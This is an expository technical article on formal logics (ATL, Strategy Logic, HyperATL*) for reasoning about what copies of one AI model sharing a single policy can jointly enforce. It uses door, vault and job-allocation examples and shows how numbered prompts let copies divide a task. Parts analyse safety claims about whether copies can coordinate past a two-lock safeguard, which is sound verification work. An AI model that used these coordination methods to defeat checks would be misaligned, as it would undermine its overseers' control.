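# Copies of one AI model as a team bound to a single shared policy

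## What coalition ability means, and why copies of one model are a special case

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language for stating what a group of agents, called a coalition, can bring about even if the rest of the system works against it. A coalition has an ability when its members have strategies that together guarantee a result, and those strategies may differ from member to member. Copies of one AI model fit this definition badly because they all run the same trained network, so two copies that receive the same input apply the same rule to it. They may therefore be unable to carry out a plan in which one goes left and the other goes right, even though two unrelated agents could do so easily.

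Computer scientists designed ATL for checking hardware, protocols and controllers. A program called a model checker takes a description of a system and a formula, and determines whether the formula is true of the system. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes ATL\*, a more expressive version of the logic, as still the dominant specification language for tools that verify multi-agent systems. The paper adds that, to its authors' knowledge, no one had used such verification to check whether agents built on large language models (LLMs) follow a negotiation protocol. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that temporal logic in general is common in work on verifying LLM agents, but many of the tools it lists use linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe single runs of a system and have no operator for what a group can force.

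### Game structures and the ability operator

In 2002 Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, gave the definitions that most later work follows. Their models are concurrent game structures, which have these parts:

- players, numbered 1 to k;
- a finite set of states, with a list of the propositions true in each;
- for every player in every state, at least one available move;
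- a transition function, which takes a state and one move from each player and returns the next state.

All players move at once, and the game goes on forever, producing an infinite sequence of states.

Two very small tasks are enough to show where copies differ from other agents. Two agents face two doors, left (L) and right (R), and each picks one without seeing the other's pick. The matching task succeeds if they pick the same door, and the splitting task succeeds if they pick different doors. As a game structure this needs a starting state q₀, two further states, and the transitions

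δ(q₀, L, L) = δ(q₀, R, R) = match

δ(q₀, L, R) = δ(q₀, R, L) = split

A strategy for a player is a function that takes any finite sequence of states so far and returns a move available in the last of them. Give a strategy to each member of a coalition A, let everyone else do anything at all, and collect the runs that can result: these are the outcomes. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true in a state when the members of A have strategies whose outcomes from that state all satisfy φ. The φ part usually begins with a temporal operator, such as X (in the next state), F (now or at some later point) or G (from now on, always). Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023), in *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing*, put the definition on one line:

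s ⊨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ if and only if ∃ f : A → Str. ∀ f′ : Ā → Str. Play(s, f ⊕ f′) ⊨ φ

Here Str is the set of all strategies, and Ā is the set of agents outside A. The functions f and f′ assign strategies to the agents in A and Ā, respectively, and Play(s, f ⊕ f′) is the single run from s when all agents follow their assigned strategies.

Alur and colleagues illustrate the operator with a train and a gate controller. The controller alone can keep the train out as long as it has not granted permission to enter. It cannot force the train in, because the train may stay where it is. Together, they can get the train through the gate.

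The order of the quantifiers matters in this definition. It fixes the coalition's strategies first and then considers every reply to them. In the matching task, whichever door player 1 alone settles on, some strategy of player 2 picks the other one, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X match is false. Swapping the quantifiers would make it true, since for each door that player 2 might pick there is a door that matches it. Alur and colleagues use a game of exactly this shape to show that player 1 can lack a strategy that enforces a match even though player 2 has no strategy that avoids one. In games where the players take turns, by contrast, one side or the other always has a winning strategy. With simultaneous moves, the definition in effect lets the outsiders see the coalition's plan before they reply, so ability in ATL is a worst-case notion.

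When the coalition contains both agents, the second quantifier has no outside agents to range over, so one pair of strategies that works is enough. The pair (L, L) matches and the pair (L, R) splits, so both ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩X match and ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩X split are true. This standard kind of coalition, whose members may each follow a different strategy, is called a free coalition.

*Comparing variants of strategic ability* (Bulling and Jamroga, 2013) contains a version of the splitting task in which two robots push a carriage from opposite sides along a circular track with three positions. Each robot either pushes or waits, and they push equally hard, so the carriage moves only when one pushes and the other waits. Neither robot can bring the carriage to position 1 alone, but together they can, for example if robot 1 always pushes and robot 2 always waits. Bulling and Jamroga add that the semantics does not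 model how the members choose between joint strategies when several would succeed, which for the carriage means how they choose who pushes.

### What agents observe and remember

The strategies above take the complete state of the system as input, which few real agents could observe. To represent an agent with imperfect information, logicians add a relation between states, written q ∼ₐ q′, which holds when agent a cannot tell q from q′. A uniform strategy prescribes the same action in any two states the agent cannot tell apart. If the agent has a memory, the condition applies to histories, so the strategy must prescribe the same action after any two histories that are equally long and look alike to the agent at every step.

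A strategy can assume perfect or imperfect information and, independently, perfect or imperfect recall, which gives four kinds of strategy. In *Alternating-time logic with imperfect recall*, Schobbens (2004) studied agents with a given amount of memory and recommended them as a realistic compromise. The usual labels come from that paper: capital I and R stand for perfect information and perfect recall, and lowercase i and r for the imperfect versions.

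| Label | Input to the strategy | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| IR | the whole history of states | none |
| Ir | the current state | none |
| iR | the whole history of states | same move after histories that look alike to the agent |
| ir | the current state | same move in states that look alike to the agent |

In plain ATL, the same formulas are true under IR and Ir, so memory makes no difference for agents with perfect information. It does matter when information is imperfect. In a second version of the carriage example, robot 1 detects only the colour of the floor, which is the same at positions 0 and 2, and robot 2 detects only its texture, which is the same at positions 0 and 1. The task is to bring the carriage to position 1 and keep it there. From position 0, the robots have no memoryless uniform strategies that do this. With memory, they can succeed if, for three steps, one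 pushes while the other waits. By then they can tell from their observations where the carriage is, so they can take it to position 1 and stop.

Bulling and Jamroga also distinguish two kinds of ability for agents with imperfect information. Objective ability requires a uniform strategy that works from the actual current state. Subjective ability requires one that also works from every state that some member cannot tell from the current one, so that the agents could identify the strategy as a good one by themselves. Bulling and Jamroga's example of agents with only objective ability is garbage-collecting robots that execute a program from the manufacturer. A copy of a language model can be in the same position, because training may have produced a policy that suits a task without giving the copy any way to recognise this.

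Uniformity constrains each agent separately, so it does not yet capture what is peculiar about copies. It links what robot 1 does in one situation to what robot 1 does in another, but not to what robot 2 does. Two agents with identical, very poor information are therefore still a free coalition. At the two doors, one can follow the uniform strategy "left" while the other follows the uniform strategy "right".

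### A copy as a policy over contexts

A language model takes a text, its context, and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Decoding settings determine how the software draws an output from those probabilities. One setting, the temperature, controls how much chance enters, and at its lowest value the software always takes the most probable continuation. The weights of the network and the decoding settings together fix one map:

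π : contexts → probability distributions over outputs

A copy is one running instance of the model, with its own context and no automatic access to the contexts of other instances. Its policy is the map π, which is the same for every copy. Everything else reaches a copy through its context, including the operator's instructions, the user's question, web search results, messages from other copies, and notes that an earlier session left in a file. In the logic, these are all observations. The prompt is also an observation, so a line such as "you are agent 2" changes the input to π but not π itself.

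This translates fairly easily into a game structure. The state of the system includes every copy's context, and copy i cannot tell two states apart when its own context is the same in both. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) defines a strategy in nearly the form needed here, as a function from an agent's local state alone to a nonempty set of events that the agent allows there. For a copy, the local state is its context, and a probability distribution replaces the set.

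Which memory variant applies depends on the software around the model, since the model keeps nothing between calls except what the software puts back into the context. If the transcript only grows, the copy has perfect recall of its own observations. If the software clears the context after every step, the copy is memoryless. A limited context window falls between the two and is closest formally to the bounded recall that Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Malvone studied for agents with imperfect information. Treating memory as part of the input is common in this field. For example, Bulling and Jamroga's proofs unfold a game into a tree whose nodes are histories, and on that tree a memoryless strategy achieves whatever a strategy with recall achieved in the original game.

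Copies of one model must satisfy one further condition: if copy i has the same context after history h as copy j has after history h′, then π assigns both the same distribution over outputs. The uniformity condition already requires this when i and j are the same copy, but extending it to different copies reduces the joint strategies available to the team. Beutner and Finkbeiner point out that ATL\* cannot express a requirement that several agents follow the same strategy, and they extend the logic with sharing constraints that can.

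Researchers in control theory and machine learning have long worked with such teams, usually because a designer wanted them. *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information* (2023) lists several motives. A designer with a large team would rather write one strategy than n of them, there may be practical or regulatory reasons for identical strategies, and some agents have no individual identity. An agent that does not know whether it is agent 1 or agent 2 cannot follow a strategy written for agent 2. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) describes a practice in reinforcement learning that is closer still to copies of a language model, in which agents gather experience separately and the training process pools it to update a single policy that they all use. That paper also notes that agents with the same strategy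 can behave differently, because what a strategy prescribes depends on the agent's state.

In the doors example, suppose both copies have the same context and the software always takes the most probable output. A free coalition of two could choose from four pairs of strategies: (L, L), (L, R), (R, L) and (R, R). The copies have only two shared policies, "left" and "right", which produce (L, L) and (R, R). Either policy solves the matching task, but the splitting task needs (L, R) or (R, L), which neither policy can produce. If the prompts number the copies, their contexts differ, and the policy "left if your number is 1, otherwise right" splits them every time.

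If two copies each pick a door by a fair coin toss, they will pick different doors half the time, but ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ requires success on every outcome, so this strategy fails. A probabilistic version of the logic requires only that the coalition can succeed with at least a stated probability. This version is often more useful for language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* treats the safety of such agents as probabilistic because their outputs are random.

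Once a model's weights, settings and starting contexts are fixed, its copies have exactly one policy, and we can only predict what they will do with it. The phrase "there exists a policy" makes sense before that point, while a developer is still choosing which policy to train or someone can still put a common instruction into every copy's context. Such an instruction leaves the weights unchanged but selects how the copies respond to whatever comes afterwards. An ability claim about copies is a claim about the best that any choice of trained policy or common instruction could achieve.

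### When it matters which way an analysis errs

Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023), in *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them*, observe that a requirement that a system should work is often a claim that its users have some ability, while many security requirements amount to a claim that an intruder lacks one. An analysis that overstates the copies' ability raises false alarms when the claim is "these copies cannot bring about X", but gives false assurance when the claim is "these copies can deliver X". Understating their ability has the opposite effect in each case.

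An analyst who treats copies of one model as a free coalition can overestimate their ability to split a task. Suppose two copies have identical contexts and no randomness, so they always act the same way. If a vault opens only when one copy works the left lock while the other works the right, the analyst will wrongly report that they can open it, which leads to some unnecessary precautions. If the copies must search two rooms between them before time runs out, the analyst will wrongly report that they can search both, and then both copies will go to the left-hand room and nobody will look in the other.

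An analyst might know that the copies share a policy but overlook that the operator's software numbers them. The analyst would then conclude that the vault is safe, even though copy 1 could take the left lock and copy 2 the right. On the search task, the same oversight is only wasteful, since the operator may buy a dispatching system the team doesn't need.

Work on imperfect information offers a way to handle such errors when an exact answer is hard to get. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) replaces the exact question with an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound tests whether the coalition could succeed with perfect information. If it could not, the real agents, who have less information, must fail too. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) uses bounds of this kind and accepts a verdict when the two agree. When they disagree,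 the result is inconclusive. The bounds always agreed in that paper's experiments.

The free coalition can serve as an upper bound for copies in the same way. Giving every copy the same deterministic policy is one way to give each copy a strategy, so a free coalition with the same observations can enforce anything the copies can enforce with such a policy. If the free coalition cannot enforce X, neither can the copies. If it can, the question stays open until someone finds a shared policy that works or proves that none exists. The argument requires a game structure that includes every message, label and tool result that can reach a copy, and it assumes that the outsiders are equally free in both analyses. If some outsiders run the same model, the copies may face fewer possible replies than the standard semantics allows, and the bound can fail.

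Even a correct verdict of inability is weaker than it may sound in a safety argument. The negation of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the coalition cannot guarantee φ against every reply, but φ may still happen by luck or with outside help. Alur and colleagues make the same distinction for a processor that needs access to a memory cell. An older logic could express only that the processor gets access if all the other processors cooperate, whereas the ATL formula requires that it can get access whatever the others do. Someone relying on the memory wants the stronger guarantee, but someone guarding the vault should also worry about the weaker possibility, because two copies that toss coins to choose which lock to try will open the vault on half of their attempts, on average.

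## Writing one policy for all copies into the logic

ATL cannot require copies of one model to use the same strategy, because its operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ quantifies over the members' strategies without naming them. Two later logics can express this requirement. In Strategy Logic, a formula can assign one strategy variable to several agents. HyperATL\*_S adds to the ATL operator a list of agents who must play the same strategy. In both logics, however, a strategy takes the history of the whole system as its input, whereas the policy shared by copies of a language model takes only each copy's own context. This difference can change the answer even in an example with only two agents and two doors.

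### One variable for several agents

Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, separate the choice of a strategy from its use. In their Strategy Logic, ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ means "there is a strategy x" and ⟦x⟧ means "for every strategy x". A binding, written (a, x), makes agent a follow strategy x. Take a system with three agents, α, β and γ, in which α and β want to avoid a failure whatever γ does. The ATL formula ⟨⟨α,β⟩⟩G ¬fail becomes

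⟨⟨x⟩⟩ ⟨⟨y⟩⟩ ⟦z⟧ (α, x)(β, y)(γ, z) G ¬fail

If α and β must share a strategy, the formula needs one variable fewer:

⟨⟨x⟩⟩ ⟦z⟧ (α, x)(β, x)(γ, z) G ¬fail

The semantics uses an assignment, a table that lists a strategy for each variable and each agent. The formula ⟨⟨x⟩⟩φ is true if there is some strategy that makes φ true when assigned to x. The formula (a, x)φ is true if φ is true when agent a is assigned the strategy listed for x. Once every agent has a strategy, the strategies determine a single run, on which the temporal part of the formula is evaluated. A strategy is a function from histories to actions and is not tied to any agent, so (α, x) and (β, x) give both agents the same function. Mogavero and colleagues point out that an earlier strategy logic by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman did not let different players share a strategy.

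Their own example of a shared variable is the formula

⟨⟨x⟩⟩ ⟦y⟧ ⟨⟨z⟩⟩ ((α, x)(β, y) X p ∧ (α, y)(β, z) X q)

Each agent has two actions, 0 and 1. From the starting state, the joint action (0, 0) leads to a state where only p is true, (0, 1) to one where both p and q are true, (1, 0) to one where only q is true, and (1, 1) back to the start. The formula is true because x can play 0, which makes p true whatever y does, and z can play the opposite of y, which makes q true.

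In this example, both agents use y but in separate runs, β in the first and α in the second. Modeling copies of one AI model requires a stronger kind of sharing, in which both agents use the same strategy in the same run. In this structure, ⟨⟨x⟩⟩(α, x)(β, x) X p is true because both agents can play 0, but the same formula with q in place of p is false because q requires them to act differently.

The notation also covers mixed teams. For two copies of one model and one copy of another, the bindings are (1, x)(2, x)(3, y), with one variable for each model.

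Agents can share a strategy only if they choose from the same actions, as they do in the structures of Mogavero and colleagues. Beutner and Finkbeiner mention that such a structure can still represent an agent who lacks some action, if the transition function treats that action as one the agent does have. But then the same choice can have different effects for agents who share a strategy. Suppose copy 2 has no permission to open the left door, and the transition function treats "left" from copy 2 as "right". If the shared strategy chooses "left", the copies go to different doors.

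### A sharing constraint on the coalition operator

HyperATL\*_S attaches the requirement to the ATL operator itself. A sharing constraint, ξ, is a set of pairs of agents, and a pair (i, j) in ξ means that i and j must play the same strategy. Beutner and Finkbeiner collect the joint strategies of A that respect the constraint in the set

shr(A, ξ) = { f : A → Str | for all i, j ∈ A, if (i, j) ∈ ξ then f(i) = f(j) }

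A constraint may link members of A with each other and outsiders with each other, but not a member with an outsider. In symbols, ξ ⊆ (A × A) ∪ (Ā × Ā).

The "Hyper" in the name refers to hyperproperties, which are properties that relate several runs of a system. To compare runs, the logic has to name them, so the operator stores each run under a path variable such as p, and match_p means that "match" is true on run p. With Π for the record of runs named so far, the semantic clause is

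s, Π ⊨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_ξ p. φ if and only if ∃ f ∈ shr(A, ξ). ∀ f′ ∈ shr(Ā, ξ). s, Π[p ↦ Play(s, f ⊕ f′)] ⊨ φ

Apart from the record of runs, the only change from ATL is that both quantifiers range over smaller sets. If ξ is empty, shr(A, ξ) contains every joint strategy of A. If ξ contains pairs of outsiders, it restricts the opponents too, which matters when they are also copies. A coalition consisting only of copies has the constraint A × A. For three copies, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) have the same effect, because equality is transitive.

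Being able to compare runs makes it possible to ask what sharing costs a team. Beutner and Finkbeiner's example is a group of robots that must reach a target:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩_{A×A} p. ⟦A⟧ p′. (¬target_p′) U target_p

The operator U means "until", and ⟦A⟧ p′ ranges over everything the robots might do without the constraint. The formula is true if the robots have a shared strategy that reaches the target at least as fast as they could with separate strategies. In the two-door game, it is true if the target is a match, because the agents can reach it in one step with either shared or separate strategies. It is false if the target is a split, because a shared strategy never produces one.

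### Why sharing never adds ability

Fix a game structure, what each agent observes and remembers, and the set O of strategies open to the opponents. Let F be the set of joint strategies of the free coalition, and let R be the subset that satisfies the sharing requirement. Suppose the copies can enforce φ. Then R contains a joint strategy f such that Play(s, f ⊕ f′) satisfies φ for every f′ in O. Since R is a subset of F, the free coalition can also use f against the same opponents, so it can enforce φ too. In HyperATL\*_S, R is a subset of F because shr(A, ξ) is always a subset of shr(A, ∅). Adding pairs to ξ never enlarges shr(A, ξ).

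The splitting task shows that the converse fails. The free coalition can use (L, R), so ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩X split is true. With ξ = {(1, 2)}, any f in shr({1, 2}, ξ) gives both agents the same function of the history. Both start with the same history, so they pick the same door, and the constrained formula is false.

The proof also requires φ to mean the same thing for both teams, which it may not if φ itself contains claims about ability. For example, "the team can reach a state in which it can no longer split up" may be true of copies and false of free agents who can always split up. This does not contradict the proof, because the second "can" is part of φ and changes meaning along with the first.

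Players in a symmetric game can still use different strategies. Some work on ATL concerns homogeneous agents, who all have the same actions and for whom the next state depends only on how many agents take each action. The two-door game is homogeneous, since it makes no difference which agent goes left. A free coalition can still split in it, because interchangeable agents can do different things. Homogeneity does not restrict the agents' strategies, so a formula about copies must separately require a shared policy, even when the game is symmetric.

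### When the shared strategy sees the whole state

In HyperATL\*_S, a strategy maps each history of complete states of the system to an action. If two copies share the strategy g, they both take the action g(h) after any history h. This is the global-state reading of "same strategy".

Under this reading, a team of copies collapses into a single player. To see this, replace the coalition A by one player, c, who has the actions of one copy, and define a new transition function

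δ′(q, a, b) = δ(q, (a, …, a), b)

where b stands for the actions of the outsiders. Whatever c does in the new game, all the copies do in the old one, so a strategy g produces the same runs in both. The copies can therefore enforce φ in the original game exactly when c can enforce φ in the new one. If each of n copies has m actions, a free coalition has mⁿ joint actions at each step, while the sharing team has m. For five copies with four actions each, that is 1,024 against 4.

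Beutner and Finkbeiner's model-checking algorithm chooses an action for each agent at each step instead of searching through entire strategies. For every pair (i, j) in ξ, it requires agents i and j to choose the same action. Beutner and Finkbeiner justify this by noting that all agents in their setting observe the complete state.

Memory and extra time don't help such a team, because the copies have the same history after every step. For example, the two robots on the circular track would always both push or both wait, so the carriage would never move.

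Numbering the copies in their prompts does not help either. The state of the system then includes both prompts, and the shared strategy receives this whole state in the same form for both copies. Nothing in it indicates which copy is using the strategy, so neither copy can tell which one it is.

### Shared variables under imperfect information

Logics with imperfect information limit what a strategy can respond to, which might seem to solve this problem. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (Berthon, Maubert and colleagues, 2018) attaches observations to strategies, whereas most earlier logics attach them to players. Its quantifier ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ᵒ means "there is a strategy x based on observation o", where o determines which states look alike and x must be uniform with respect to o. This lets a player's observation change during a run.

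Two agents with different observations cannot really share a variable in this logic, because x has only one observation, o, and any agent bound to x uses it. The strategy is still a function of the whole system's history, and o only limits which differences in that history can affect the action. Both agents therefore take the action x(h) after a history h, so the team again acts as a single player, this time with observation o. Making o finer gives this player more information but never lets the two agents act differently after the same history.

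*MCMAS-SLK* (Čermák, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2014) describes a model checker for a version of Strategy Logic with memoryless strategies and operators for knowledge. In its models, each agent has its own local state, so two agents bound to the same strategy variable x can have different observations. For every variable x in a formula φ, the tool collects the agents bound to x in a set, sharing(φ, x), and looks for one strategy for all of them. It stores a single action for each class of global states under a relation written ∼ with a superscript C, the usual notation for common knowledge.

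*An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) defines the relation with this notation. Two states are in the same class if a chain of states connects them and, at every link, at least one agent cannot tell the two neighbouring states apart. This follows naturally if a single function of the global state must be uniform for all the sharing agents at once. The agents then act alike and respond only to their common knowledge, which may be less than any one of them knows.

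The carriage robots show how severe this can be. Robot 1 cannot distinguish positions 0 and 2, and robot 2 cannot distinguish positions 0 and 1. Because position 0 is in both pairs, a shared strategy must prescribe the same action at all three positions, even though each robot can tell one position from the other two. Čermák and colleagues tested their tool on a cryptographic protocol and a cake-cutting problem, but in neither test did two agents share a variable within one run.

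Huang and van der Meyden's logic includes each agent i's strategy in the global state as a component called σ(i). Its basic comparison is between one agent's component in two different states, so it does not directly compare the strategies of two agents. A modeller could still admit only runs in which all the copies have the same strategy. The logic also has an operator for what follows from agent i's local state together with i's strategy. Under that restriction, a copy can deduce as much from its local state and its own policy as it could from its local state and the policies of the whole team.

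### Sharing a function of one's own context

Write cᵢ(h) for the context of copy i after history h. All contexts belong to one set, the possible input texts, so the same function can apply to any of them. If π is a deterministic policy, copy i has the strategy fᵢ(h) = π(cᵢ(h)). The two readings of "same strategy" are then conditions on the strategies of copies i and j:

- global-state reading: fᵢ(h) = fⱼ(h) for every history h;
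- local-observation reading: if cᵢ(h) = cⱼ(h′), then fᵢ(h) = fⱼ(h′), for all histories h and h′.

The local condition holds for all pairs of copies exactly when a shared policy exists. If such a policy exists, equal contexts lead to equal actions. Conversely, suppose the strategies satisfy the condition. For each text w that can occur as a context, let π(w) be the action of any copy that has w as its context after some history. The condition guarantees that this action is the same for every such copy and history. π can assign any action to texts that never occur as contexts. Since the condition includes uniformity, the strategies that satisfy it are among those of a free coalition with the same observations, and the inclusion proof applies without change.

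An ordinary model of imperfect information is not enough to check this condition. It records which states each agent cannot tell apart, but not whether copy 1 reads the same text in one state as copy 2 reads in another. Suppose both copies can distinguish two states, q and q′. In one system, both copies read "red" in q and "blue" in q′. In another, copy 1 reads the same words as before, but copy 2 reads "blue" in q and "red" in q′. The indistinguishability relations are identical in the two systems. Yet no shared policy assigns the copies different actions in either state of the first system, while the policy "left on red, right on blue" does so in both states of the second. An analyst therefore has to include each copy's context in the model.

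The usual definition of perfect recall compares only histories of equal length, which in effect gives every agent a clock. A copy of a language model has a clock only if its context shows the time. If an operator runs one copy on Monday and another on Tuesday with the same prompt and deterministic decoding, both will give the same output. A condition limited to histories of equal length would wrongly allow the outputs to differ, so the local condition covers h and h′ of any lengths.

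The two readings coincide when every copy's context is a complete record of the history, written in the same form for all. Otherwise, either reading can attribute more ability to the copies than the other does. The global-state reading misses some ways of dividing up a task, but it can also treat a copy as having information it lacks. In one example, an outsider hides a prize behind a door while only copy 1 watches, and both copies must then open that door without communicating. Copy 2 has the same context wherever the prize is, so its strategy must always pick the same door and will fail for at least one location of the prize. Under the global-state reading, however, the shared strategy "open the door with the prize" succeeds.

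The table shows whether each team can guarantee success. In the first two rows, the copies have identical contexts.

| Task | Free coalition with own observations | Shared strategy, global-state reading | Shared policy, local-observation reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | yes | yes | yes |
| Splitting | yes | no | no |
| Matching, numbered prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| Splitting, numbered prompts | yes | no | yes |
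| Prize task | no | yes | no |

The last row is consistent with the inclusion proof, which compares teams with the same information. The encoding in MCMAS-SLK gives "yes" for the matching tasks and "no" for the other three. It is right about the prize task but wrong, at least for language models, about splitting with numbered prompts.

The local-observation reading is the right one for copies of a language model, because their shared policy takes only each copy's own context as input, and that context can contain facts specific to that copy. The global-state reading better suits a central controller that broadcasts one command to many machines.

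Even if the game structure includes the copies' prompts, an analyst who writes the sharing constraint in HyperATL\*_S will therefore wrongly conclude that numbered copies cannot open the two-lock vault.

### Expressing the local reading with existing logics

*Hyper Strategy Logic* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2024) combines strategy variables with the comparison of runs. In this logic, HyperSL, a formula assigns a strategy profile to each run. For example, the profile (x, y, y) gives strategy x to agent 1 and strategy y to agents 2 and 3. Every HyperATL\*_S formula has an equivalent in HyperSL.

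Strategies in HyperSL again see the whole state, but the logic can still describe agents who see less, because uniformity is a condition on pairs of runs. Beutner and Finkbeiner use this fact to translate any model-checking problem from the logic of Berthon and colleagues into HyperSL. *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (2025) also describes a connection in the other direction, using imperfect information to simulate several executions inside one larger system. Model checking is undecidable for both logics.

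The local-observation condition has the same form as uniformity, except that it looks at a different copy on each run. For two copies with strategies x₁ and x₂ and no outsiders, one can write it as

∀y. ∀z. ((X same) W different)[p : (x₁, y), p′ : (z, x₂)]

Here "different" is true when copy 1's context on run p differs from copy 2's context on run p′, and "same" is true when the latest actions of these two copies agree. The operator W means that the left side holds until the right side does, or forever if the right side never does. The game structure must record contexts and latest actions, and a full formula also needs a condition that compares each copy with itself. Beutner and Finkbeiner prove the translation only for uniformity, so the version for copies is an adaptation rather than a published theorem. This version still has the clock problem, because HyperSL moves through the two runs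 in step and so never compares Monday's copy with Tuesday's.

For memoryless policies there is a simpler method, which changes the game structure and leaves the logic alone. Replace the n copies by a single player, c, and divide each step of the original game into n calls. In call i, player c sees only the context of copy i and chooses an action, which the structure stores. After the last call, the stored actions and the outsiders' actions determine the next state, as in the original game. Two calls look alike to c whenever the contexts are the same text, even if they belong to different copies:

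(q, i) ∼ (q′, j) if and only if cᵢ(q) = cⱼ(q′)

A memoryless uniform strategy for c is a function from contexts to actions, which is exactly a deterministic shared policy. The runs of the two games correspond, except that each step of the old game takes n steps in the new one, so the formula must be adjusted, for instance by replacing each X operator with n of them. With that adjustment, ordinary ATL with memoryless uniform strategies (the ir variant) expresses what the copies can enforce under the local-observation reading.

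Player c must not remember earlier calls, because otherwise it could use copy 1's context when acting for copy 2. This takes nothing away from the copies, because whatever they remember is in their contexts, which are part of the state. In the two-door game, c receives two calls before the doors open. If the prompts are identical, it has to give the same answer twice, but if one prompt contains the number 1 and the other the number 2, it can answer "left" to the first and "right" to the second.

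## When different observations remove the restriction

A single policy restricts a team only when the team's plan requires two copies to act differently after reading the same text. If that never happens, as with the numbered prompts in the two-door game, the copies can do whatever a free coalition with the same observations can do. Deterministic copies in a fully symmetric situation are at the other extreme, because their contexts stay the same however long they run.

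### Merging several strategies into one policy

Take a free coalition whose members choose their actions from their own contexts. Member i follows a policy of its own, πᵢ, and so has the strategy fᵢ(h) = πᵢ(cᵢ(h)). Suppose that no text can ever be the context of two different copies, even at different times. Then one policy reproduces the whole joint strategy:

π(w) = πᵢ(w), where i is the only copy that can have w as its context

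If no copy can ever have the text w as its context, π(w) can be any action. After every history h, copy i has the context cᵢ(h), which no other copy can have, so π gives it the action πᵢ(cᵢ(h)) = fᵢ(h). The copies therefore act as the free coalition would, whatever the outsiders do. Since the copies can never do more than the free coalition, both groups have the same abilities.

The condition covers different times because a copy may have no clock. Most plans need much less, though. Let f be one particular joint plan, and let H be the set of histories that can occur when the team follows f. A shared policy can carry out f exactly when

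if cᵢ(h) = cⱼ(h′), then fᵢ(h) = fⱼ(h′), for all copies i and j and all h and h′ in H

This is the local-observation condition, restricted to histories that the plan allows. If it holds, let π(w) be the action that f gives to any copy with context w after a history in H. The team starts from the same state under π and f. As long as its history is in H, it takes the same joint action under both, so the next history is also in H and the runs are the same. Conversely, any policy gives equal contexts equal actions, so no policy can carry out a plan that breaks the condition. Copies can therefore enforce φ exactly when some plan that meets the condition enforces φ. For subjective ability, H must include the histories from every starting state that some copy cannot tell from the actual one.

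A team of robots that runs a restaurant may need only two labels, "cook" and "waiter". Two cooks with the same context will do the same thing, which is harmless if the plan assigns them the same action. When one cook sees a pan on fire and the other does not, their contexts differ and so can their actions. It is also harmless for contexts to coincide in situations that never arise. For example, if pressing a reset button would erase the labels, the plan still works as long as the robots never press it and no outsider can.

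### Three copies and three jobs

Suppose three copies must cover three jobs, "search", "draft" and "check", and each copy picks one job without seeing what the others pick. A free coalition has 3³ = 27 joint actions, and six of them cover all the jobs. Copies with identical prompts have only three deterministic policies, one for each job, so all three copies do the same job and leave the other two undone.

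Now suppose the operator numbers the prompts 1 to 3. A policy is then a function from {1, 2, 3} to the jobs, and there are 27 such functions, one for each joint action of the free coalition. Six of them cover all the jobs. If the operator instead gives two copies the number 1 and the third the number 2, there are nine policies, none of which covers more than two jobs. In general, a team with k different contexts can do at most k different jobs in one step.

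Even when each copy receives a different number, 21 of the 27 policies fail, including the three that ignore the number. The numbers make success possible, but only if the policy maps each one to a different job. An instruction to all the copies, such as "1 searches, 2 drafts, 3 checks", can provide this mapping. If each copy's prompt names its job directly, no further convention is needed. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained language models use such numbers reliably.

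The set of labels the operator might choose from also matters. Suppose each copy gets a name from a list of four and knows only its own. Any policy maps at least two of the four names to the same job, so it fails whenever the three names chosen include both of those. If every copy can see all the names in use, the policy "rank the names alphabetically and take the job with your rank" always works.

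Copies can also compare labels by exchanging messages. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes a classic method for computers arranged in a ring. Each computer sends its number clockwise and passes on only numbers larger than its own and any it has already received. Only the largest number gets all the way round, and the computer that receives its own number back becomes the leader. Every computer runs the same program, which works for any set of distinct numbers. The other computers cannot detect that the election is over until the leader sends another message round the ring. The leader can then assign the jobs.

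### Labels in multi-agent learning

In 2016 and 2017, two groups in multi-agent reinforcement learning added a label identifying the agent to its observations, so that one shared network could treat agents differently. In *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) called this technique agent indication and proved that it allows one network policy to be optimal for different agents.

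Their lemma is a version of the merging theorem for policies that assign probabilities to actions on the basis of the current observation. If no two agents can receive the same observation, one policy can work out from the observation which agent it is controlling and then use that agent's own policy. If the agents' observations overlap, a designer can replace each observation ω of agent i by the pair (ω, i). The merged policy is then

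π((ω, i), a) = πᵢ(ω, a)

where each side is the probability of action a. For copies of a language model, the whole context takes the place of the current observation, so the same argument covers policies with memory. The lemma as printed explains "disjoint" as meaning only that the agents' sets of observations are not equal. This is too weak, since {red, blue} and {blue, green} are different sets, yet both agents could see blue. The proof relies on the correct condition, that the sets have no member in common.

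Terry and colleagues also used five video games to compare four ways of showing the label in image observations, with unlabelled images as a control. In a game where bankers and prospectors cooperate, the best configuration added a plain black or white layer and scored 40, while the best with any other kind of label scored 12. In a game with two identical players, six of the ten best configurations used no label.

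The theorem guarantees that a suitable policy exists, but training may not find it. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, using simulated agents that had to move to a landmark of their own colour but could not see any agent's colour. The scores below are for 30 agents and five colours, and closer to zero is better.

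| Training method | Same sensors for all | Different sensors for each colour |
|---|---|---|
| One network, no labels | −1,438 | −1,423 |
| One network, numbered agents | −547 | −948 |
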